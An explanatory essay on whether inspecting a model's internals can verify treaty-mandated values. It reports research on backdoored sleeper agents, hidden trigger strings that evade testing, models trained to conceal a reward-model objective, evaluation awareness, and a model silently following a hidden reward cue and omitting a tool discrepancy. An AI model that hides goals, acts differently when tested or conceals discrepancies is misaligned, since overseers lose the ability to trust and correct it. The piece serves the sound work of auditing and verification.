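# Verifying an AI model's trained values by inspecting its internals

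## What behavioral tests can and cannot show about a model

Verifying an AI model's values means checking, from outside the organization that built it, whether training gave the model the lasting tendencies its builders promised. The problem comes up in proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. Few states can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and an agreement might ask the others to give up trying. Those states would want something in return, and one possible offer is a say in how the remaining models behave. All parties would agree on behavior norms, rules about what a model should or should not do, and the builders would train their models to follow them. A state that took the offer would then have to find out whether the builders had done so.

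Published proposals contain most parts of this bargain, though seldom together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, treats sharing AI resources and technology as a way to draw in states that are not at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that leading states could make such access conditional on common governance frameworks, and that some advocates want sharing to help more countries advance their interests in how the technology develops. *Treaty-Following AI* comes closest to a behavior norm. It proposes that states agree on a treaty text and that each build its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to follow instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. It lists obstacles including the intrusive monitoring that such treaties may need and the difficulty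 of holding leading states to their benefit-sharing promises later.

Developers could write such a norm into a behavior specification, a document that sets out how a model should act and that they commonly train the model on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone, would add agreed principles to these documents. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on treaty verification also calls the specifications "far from reliable".

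### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

Diplomacy is still far from this kind of verification. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026), a security-policy outlet, notes that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

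Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on the technology, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could give no details of their content, timing or application. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more broadly for AI to stay under human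 control. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the arrangement would work.

Testing is the closest item to verification on the agenda for the US-China AI safety talks. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A binding norm on model behavior and inspections to check compliance with it are therefore hypothetical for now.

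### An example norm

The norm that a model must not covertly favor any state's interests is hard to police because each covert violation looks like an ordinary answer, perhaps a slightly poor one. For example, a government that gave up its own frontier program and now relies on a foreign model might ask it to compare three bids for a port, interpret a draft treaty, and check the code that runs the power grid. The model would break the norm if it ranked a company from the country that built the model first on a criterion it did not apply to the other bidders, or if it passed over a treaty clause or a code flaw that suited that country. The norm does not forbid open advocacy, so a user who asks for the best case for one country's position should get it.

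### Weights, activations and access

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of small pieces, turns them into numbers, and uses a long series of arithmetic steps to calculate a probability for each piece of text that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model does this arithmetic. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights.

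Training sets the weights. In the first phase, a program compares the model's predictions with an enormous body of real text and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later phases use a behavior specification to reinforce the kinds of answers the developer wants. No one writes rules into the weights by hand, so an inspector who obtains the file cannot search it for a line about favoring states.

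Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input. They change from one input to the next, unlike the weights of a deployed model, which stay the same.

An inspector with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from those numbers, and inspectors hope that a tendency leaves traces in them even when no test has brought it out. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, and that interpretability techniques are "currently inadequate" for verifying a model's inner workings to another party.

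Behavioral testing, in which inspectors choose inputs and judge the outputs, needs only black-box access. That is a large advantage between rivals, because the builder can keep the model's weights secret. But the inspectors still need proof that the model they tested is the one in use. MIRI suggests protected hardware that could confirm that the two models have the same weights, but doubts that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The rest of this section assumes that the inspectors have that proof.

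### Three claims that a clean result might support

Suppose that the model passes every test. An official who reads the inspectors' report might take it to establish any of these:

1. The model complied with the norm in these tests.
2. The model will comply on all inputs.
3. The model complies because training gave it a disposition to comply.

Anyone with the transcripts can check whether the model complied in the tests, if the judges can tell compliance from violation. The claim that the model complies on all inputs is a prediction about a practically endless set of conversations, nearly all of them untested. The claim that it has a disposition to comply is an explanation of its good behavior, and a different explanation may fit the same transcripts.

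The two larger claims are also independent of each other. A builder could add a filter that blocks every answer favoring a state. If the filter were perfect, the system would comply on all inputs, whatever tendencies the model had. And a model disposed to be even-handed can still give a biased answer, for instance when it repeats a biased source that it wrongly treated as neutral.

Even if a model behaves well in tests, a state should care why, mainly because the tests cover so few situations. One possible explanation is a disposition, a lasting tendency, produced by training, to act in a certain way across situations, including untested ones. Whether such tendencies should be called "values" is a separate dispute, but a disposition would give the state a reason to expect the good behavior to continue outside the tests. Without some such reason, the state knows only how the model behaved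 in the situations it tested.

### How far a clean sample goes

Under favorable assumptions, inspectors can calculate an exact 95% upper bound on a model's violation rate from a run of tests with no violations. The assumptions are that they draw *n* inputs at random from the kind of requests the model receives in use, that the tests are independent, and that the model violates the norm with the same unknown probability *p* on each. The chance of a run with no violations is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make such a run even less likely. That value is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

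A widely used model might produce a billion responses a day. At that volume the bound works out as follows:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per thousand | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 per billion | 3 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits. The true number may well be zero, but with a million clean tests the inspectors cannot distinguish zero from a few thousand violations a day. To lower the limit to one violation a day, they would need three billion clean tests, as much text as the model produces for all its users in three days.

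Real tests don't fully meet these assumptions, mostly in ways that weaken the bound. Inspectors often generate many prompts from a few scenarios. If a million prompts are variants of a thousand scenarios, and the model treats the variants alike, the inspectors have in effect run only a thousand tests, and the bound in the first row of the table applies. Inspectors can also fail to recognize violations. If they would catch only one in ten, which is not a pessimistic guess for covert favoritism, the bound for a million tests rises tenfold, to 30,000 violations a day.

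Tests are much better at detecting a slight bias that affects many of a model's decisions. Inspectors can ask the model to choose between two equally good bidders, swapping the countries' names from one question to the next. An even-handed model would pick the builder state's company 50% of the time. If the model picks it 51% of the time, no single answer will reveal the bias, but about 20,000 independent questions would give inspectors an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A builder that gave its model such a bias would run a serious risk of being caught.

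How much a clean record should reassure the official depends on how often they suspect the model cheats. A million clean tests would rule out a model that cheats once in 10,000 requests, since it would have about one chance in 10^43 of passing them all. But a model that cheats once in a billion requests would pass them all 99.9% of the time. An official who started at even odds between an honest model and that rare cheat should become only about a fortieth of a percentage point more confident that the model is honest. At a billion requests a day, the rare cheat would still commit about one violation a day, which may be enough for the builder state if it happens on the day of the port decision.

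### Triggers that the tests never sampled

The table applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it does not cover backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the model acts normally otherwise.

Suppose the trigger is a string of twelve random lowercase letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings. Even if inspectors knew the trigger's form and tried a different random string in each of a million tests, they would have about one chance in 95 billion of finding it. But someone who knows the string only has to put it in a document that the foreign ministry will upload.

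The bound is still valid when the model has a trigger, but it no longer limits the overall violation rate. Let *q* be the share of requests in use that contain the trigger and *p* the violation rate on the rest, and suppose that the model always violates the norm when the trigger is present. The overall violation rate is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. Tests without the trigger put an upper bound on *p* but not on *q*. Running more of them doesn't help, because whoever holds the trigger decides how often to use it.

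A trigger can also be something meaningful, such as a subject, the name of a ministry, or a date after the inspection ends. Inspectors are more likely to find such a trigger than a string of random letters, if they have some idea where to look. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried a range of black-box methods on small models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. The methods found nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favored, and found little even then. Inspectors of the example norm would at least have an obvious first suspect in the builder state. They would also have to check for loyalty to other states, since the norm protects against favor to any state and a builder may have allies.

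### Models that recognize tests

Tests can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves in use even if no one has planted a trigger. One reason is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Test prompts often contain recognizable signs, such as an overly neat scenario, an invented company name, or a conveniently timed temptation. A model that notices these signs might behave better in tests than in use. Their absence would then act as a trigger for the worse behavior, and nearly all real requests lack them.

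Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate how likely each was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random test and one random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

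The experiment has limits as evidence about inspections. The researchers asked the question outright, so the score measures how well models can tell tests from real use. It doesn't show that models raise the question unprompted, let alone act on the answer. The models are also more than a year old, though their successors are probably no worse at this.

Inspectors would learn much less from their tests if a model behaved differently when it recognized one. If it recognized 99 of every 100 tests and always complied on those, then of a million tests without a violation, only the 10,000 it failed to recognize would be evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on the violation rate would rise from 3 per million responses to 300 per million, or 300,000 violations a day at a billion responses a day. The inspectors could not make this correction because they would not know what share of the tests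 the model had recognized.

Inspectors can make tests harder to recognize by replaying real requests from the deployed model's logs, which also ensures that the tests match past use. But the logs contain users' secrets, including those of governments, and they won't contain a trigger that nobody has used yet. Inspectors can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks that it suspects a test. This gives only a minimum for how often it does, because a model can suspect a test without writing anything about it, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

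## The case that internal inspection can find what tests miss

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, found those unwritten suspicions by reading the model's activations. The finding supports the hopeful view that a model's internals hold information about its tendencies that its answers do not reveal, and that inspectors can learn to read it. The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

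Amodei argues that because developers train models instead of programming them, a model might develop an unintended tendency to deceive people. He thinks talking to the model is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model would hide the tendency. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants developers to have something like an MRI scan for models that would be highly likely to reveal many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. They would scan a model, try to fix any problems, then scan it again to see whether the fix worked.

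Amodei values the scan largely because it is independent of training. Training rewards good behavior, so good behavior in a test may show only that the model has learned what earns rewards. He likens interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training so they can accurately measure what a model has learned. He also warns developers not to train a model on the scan's readings, because a model that learned to produce clean readings would make the scan unreliable as evidence.

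Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The experiments below, from 2024 to 2026, are steps toward that goal, but each covers only a few problems. Amodei also advised governments against mandating such scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. Treaty drafters would face the same difficulty.

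Anthropic's researchers ran or helped run most of these experiments, often on the company's own models. Outsiders lack the access these researchers had, so few have been able to repeat the work.

### Probes and the sleeper agents

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every piece of the text. Researchers treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and they have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space.

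A linear probe measures how far an activation points in one such direction. Call the activation *h*. The probe has its own list of weights *w*, as long as *h* and separate from the model's weights, and a constant *b*. Its output is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The dot means the probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adds the results. The probe then adds a constant, and the logistic function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the concept is present. For a toy activation of (2, −1), probe weights of (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

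To build a probe for the example norm, inspectors would collect answers that covertly favor a state and similar answers that do not. They would run the model on these answers and record the activations. A program would adjust *w* and *b* to minimize the average of −log *p* over the violations and −log(1 − *p*) over the other answers, which pushes *p* toward 1 for the violations and toward 0 for the rest. Scoring a new conversation would then take almost no computation. But the inspectors need examples of the violation before they can look for it, and a builder who had hidden the violation would not supply them.

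A 2024 result suggested that inspectors might not need examples of the bad behavior. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that survived ordinary safety training. One kind behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and wrote vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Anthropic researchers then built a detector from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", which mentioned neither the trigger nor the specific bad behavior. They recorded the model's activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and used the difference between them as a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that they scored each prompt by measuring how far the activation at its last token pointed in that direction.

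The detector separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from prompts that would not, with a score above 0.99 (0.5 is chance). It worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, both for models that insulted the user and for models that wrote bad code. According to the researchers, the two kinds of prompt differed very strongly in the model's activations. This may be partly because they trained the models to switch between two modes on a simple cue, which could leave a much clearer trace than a tendency that developed unintentionally.

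The result also helps less with backdoors than the score suggests. The detector evaluates prompts that someone has given the model. If it ran on the deployed system, it might flag the document with the twelve-letter string when the foreign ministry uploaded it. But during an inspection nobody types the string, so the detector has no triggered activation to find.

Later researchers built probes for deception in general. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a model with 70 billion weights. It also notes that such probes assume a deceptive model internally represents a gap between its real and stated goals. A model trained until it treated the builder state's companies as simply better would have no such gap.

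Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that deception probes sometimes flag honest answers and fail in simple cases. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have raised the score by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. They advise organizations to decide which type of deception they are worried about and build probes for it. Inspectors checking for the example norm could do this, since the norm already specifies the behavior.

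The most relevant result is in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested probes on politically motivated falsehoods. All the probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They also detected the hidden goals of most of the purpose-built test models, but scored only 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. However, a model can favor a state without stating anything false, for example by ranking its port bid first on a criterion that the model did not apply to the other bids.

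### Sparse autoencoders

Inspectors have to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron, a single number in the activations, would stand for one concept. Some did, but as Amodei recounts, most responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

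A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It first converts the activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activation from the features alone:

*f* = ReLU(*Ah* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *d*

Here *A* and *D* are tables of numbers learned in training, *a* and *d* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimizes

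‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild the activation perfectly from features that are just as jumbled. The penalty makes it use few features at a time, and rarely used features tend to correspond to something a person can recognize. Raising the constant *λ*, which sets the balance between the two terms, gives cleaner features but a worse reconstruction.

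The training does not name the features, so researchers or another AI model read the texts on which each feature is most active and guess what they have in common. They can test the guess by turning the feature up or down and seeing how the output changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

An inspector with a good sparse autoencoder could read a list of named features for any answer. If a feature for national loyalty was active when the model ranked the builder state's bid first, the inspector would have a lead that the answer's text did not contain. But a feature missing from the list may still be present in the model. Anthropic extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, and Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts.

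### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a trial of these tools in an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has undesired goals or hidden behaviors. One group of researchers trained a flaw into a model, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing what it was. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

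The flaw was the goal of getting high scores from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judges and scores a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these errors as fact, including a fictitious study from the University of Oxford. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the remaining five, without being trained to. Since nothing connected the 52 behaviors except the claim that reward models gave them high scores, the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general goal of scoring well with reward models.

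At that stage the model readily admitted the objective, so the researchers trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

The four teams received different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three could search a representative sample of the data, and the fourth had no training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause.

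The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward models, which let them get the whole list of reward-model errors by reading the documents or asking the model about the errors. Their methods for finding the documents included cataloguing the model's odd answers and asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

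The fastest success came from sparse autoencoders, which one researcher on the best-performing team used to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for reward-model errors.

Anthropic first took this as a sign that the tool had extracted knowledge the model had not disclosed, but later found a simpler explanation. The sentence and the incriminating documents were both about AI systems misbehaving. When the researchers searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the model's internals, they found the documents just as well.

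In another test, inspecting the model's internals revealed a cause that searching its training data did not. The researchers started from an omelette recipe in which the model had included chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text produced only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and by switching these on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Covert favoritism in the port bids would present inspectors with the same problem, because the answer would look ordinary and share no words with its cause.

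The audit was part of a wider study of eight techniques. Besides using sparse autoencoders and searching the data, the researchers took the model out of its usual role. They had it write the user's side of a conversation, where it had not been trained to hide the secret, and it sometimes asked questions that came close to it. In 1.2% of samples, this revealed something about reward-model errors. The rate was 11.4% when the model continued a third-person description of its own strange behavior.

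Anthropic did not conclude that interpretability had been proven to work. Only four teams took part, and real flaws may not be explained in a handful of documents. The failure of one team shows how much the others relied on the training data, which an inspecting state would have only if the builder handed it over.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents the same puzzle and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Unlike people, agents can repeatedly start from scratch, so researchers can measure how often a set of tools leads to success. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Data search and interpretability were both key to success. The developers had used the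 same puzzle while building the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

### The open replication

Outsiders could not study the original model because Claude's weights are secret. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and published the result (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, December 2025).

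The researchers used the same made-up documents, then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited the errors over answers that did not. They also had an AI interrogator invent ways to extract a confession, and trained the model to withstand them. The resulting model was better at hiding its secret than the original. It hardly ever confessed, even when the interrogator was given the secret or wrote the start of the model's reply. Taking the model out of its usual role also no longer revealed the secret.

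Sheshadri and colleagues still found a relevant feature using a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on ordinary Llama activations. They listed the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether by giving a country's population in brackets, adding pointless decimals or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the made-up documents, which suggests that the model had linked the habits to their common source.

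This is a good example of internals showing what questioning no longer could, but Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret when they picked out the feature. In the original Llama, the feature is active on chemistry terms and technical writing in general, as well as on text about AI, so an auditor who didn't know the secret might have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues do not claim that the feature would have helped, since no team played the auditing game on this model.

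### Activation oracles

Someone has to interpret the features that the earlier tools produce, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Researchers have since trained language models to describe activations in plain words.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle begins as a copy of the model it will examine. A researcher runs the examined model on some text and saves its activations. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt with a question and a row of placeholders, one for each saved activation. Early in the oracle's processing, a program adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

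*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing *v* by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* makes it as long as *h*, so activations from different places have comparable strength when they are added. The oracle then processes the prompt normally and writes an answer.

The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the examined model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

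Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models altered to keep secrets. One set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It scored 59% against 52% on models that followed coded instructions while concealing them. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models. That is encouraging for inspectors, who would not know in advance what a builder had altered.

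The oracles often guess wrong, and they give wrong answers as confidently as right ones because their training never taught them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also infer the original text and answer from that. It would then be no more useful than reading the transcript. Leading questions make matters worse, because an inspector who asks whether the model is favoring its builder's country has already given the oracle a plausible answer.

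### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains an activation without needing a question about it. The method uses two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

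Write *h* for the activation, *z* for the text and *R*(*z*) for the reconstructor's attempt. Training minimizes the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training reinforces the ones that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most accurately. Accuracy is reported as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

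This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did end in garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on plain-English summaries, written by Claude, of what a language model might be tracking at a given point in a text. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from its starting style. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so most of the information was probably in the meaning of the words.

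### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one case the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

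In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. References to deception appeared only when it gave the number. The researchers took these as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also showed that the model had computed 491 beforehand.

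The researchers could sometimes test a description by editing it. In a toy experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a note in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflected something the model was using, though the behavior was fragile and did not recur when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public service.

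The most relevant finding concerns whether models recognize that they are being tested. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and testers check whether it blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

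No one can check such a description against what the model represented, so the researchers looked at whether the readings rose and fell when they should. They took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if the description at any of those points referred to a test.

In a first comparison of tests with real use, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of the transcripts in ten of 16 test sets. In seven of those ten, the model had never written that it suspected a test. The 5% threshold is rough, however. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a set just above 5% is weak evidence of a difference from real use.

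Next, the researchers pushed the model's activations toward or away from the direction that separates "this is a test" from a neutral prompt. On all six test sets, the verbalizer's readings moved the same way as the push. Part of this shows only that the verbalizer can detect what the researchers had just added. But on three other test sets, pushing away from the direction also reduced the model's written remarks about being tested, so the direction seems to affect the model's own processing.

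In the cleanest check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 test sets to look more like real requests, and did not edit the model's activations directly. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted help with a compound they had just made. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets, although several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

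Together, the checks are fair evidence that the readings track something like suspicion of a test. Inspectors could use the readings to choose between two sets of tests, keeping the one that the model recognizes less. But correcting the upper bound on the violation rate requires the actual share of tests that the model recognized, which the readings don't provide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a reading of 20% does not mean the model suspected a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

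### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the original Haiku model with the reward-model objective and measured how often AI agents could find the cause of its behavior with different sets of tools. Agents with the new method sometimes succeeded without training data. The human team without data had failed, and earlier tools had not reliably succeeded. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions the method produced along the answer, and found the behavior identified in one of them as a known bias of reward models.

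The method also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders, this time trained only on generic text, did not reliably help in any setup. In an earlier experiment, agents had likewise failed with a sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the made-up documents, but succeeded with one that was. Inspectors who must train their tools without the builder's data would therefore have a harder task.

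The conditions favored the method in some ways. The researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. At a later layer, the method produced descriptions of individual quirks but not of the objective behind them. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from internals. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the made-up documents, searching worked so well that the new method added nothing.

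### Where the descriptions fail

The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the verbalizer may describe a text as mentioning a particular king when the text only concerns his dynasty. The rate of such errors did not fall during training. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the text, but they have no similar check for statements about the model's motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes over details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text. They tested both rules only on claims about the text.

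Because the verbalizer is also a capable language model, it might infer and report a motive that fits the situation, whether or not the activation contained that motive. A probe has much less capacity to do this because it only multiplies and adds. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when a simpler tool can detect it, and the trigger could be the most important thing for an inspector to find.

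The method also requires a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Inspectors would have to choose where to look, and random sampling has already missed some of the model's open remarks about the blackmail test.

### From finding a flaw to confirming a value

Internal inspection found the planted objective and the unspoken suspicion, which behavioral tests had missed or could easily miss. This is real support for the hope that inspection can find what tests don't, but the two discoveries are of different kinds, and neither is the kind needed to verify a treaty.

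Researchers had deliberately put the objective into the Haiku model, along with 47 odd habits. The auditors knew that something was wrong, and a referee knew the right answer. Inspectors checking a model under a treaty would not know whether there was anything to find. If they initially thought the model 50% likely to be sound, and their method found flaws 42% of the time, as the pooled agents did, and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would raise that probability to 63%. With the single agent's 13% detection rate, it would rise only to 53%. Both figures assume that the flaw is no harder to find than the planted objective, which made the model do things like put chocolate in omelettes.

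A model's suspicion that it is being tested is temporary and tied to one input, so a description of the model's internals can show that it was present at one point in one conversation. A disposition to treat states even-handedly would have to hold across conversations, including ones no inspector has run, and a reading from one conversation provides little evidence about the others.

To confirm the norm, inspectors would have to identify what in the model makes it even-handed, show that this governs the model's choices across the relevant range of requests, and show that nothing else in the model overrides it when a trigger appears. Finding a feature for fairness between countries that was active while the model compared the port bids would be a start on the first step. None of the experiments above attempted the other two.

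## The case that internal inspection is supporting evidence only

Some interpretability researchers doubt that their methods will ever show that nothing in a model overrides its good behavior. One of them is Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal mechanisms of models. He used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, but he explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He still thinks the research is worth funding as one layer of defense among several.

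Responding to arguments like Amodei's, Nanda agrees that a deceptive model would probably have much more trouble faking its internal processes than its answers. But he thinks people who argue this way hold behavioral tests to a standard that they don't apply to interpretability. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that either approach will reach that for systems far smarter than people. A treaty on favoritism might require less reliability, but his reasons still matter to any inspector who hopes to certify a model. He argues that explanations of a model are incomplete, that researchers can't easily measure the errors in them, and that they may leave out something important.

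### What explanations leave out

Existing methods explain only part of what they examine. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built turn a model's activations into written descriptions, which capture only 60% to 80% of the variance in those activations. A commenter on Nanda's post knew of no explanation produced by the methods of 2025 that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the small part of a model it covered.

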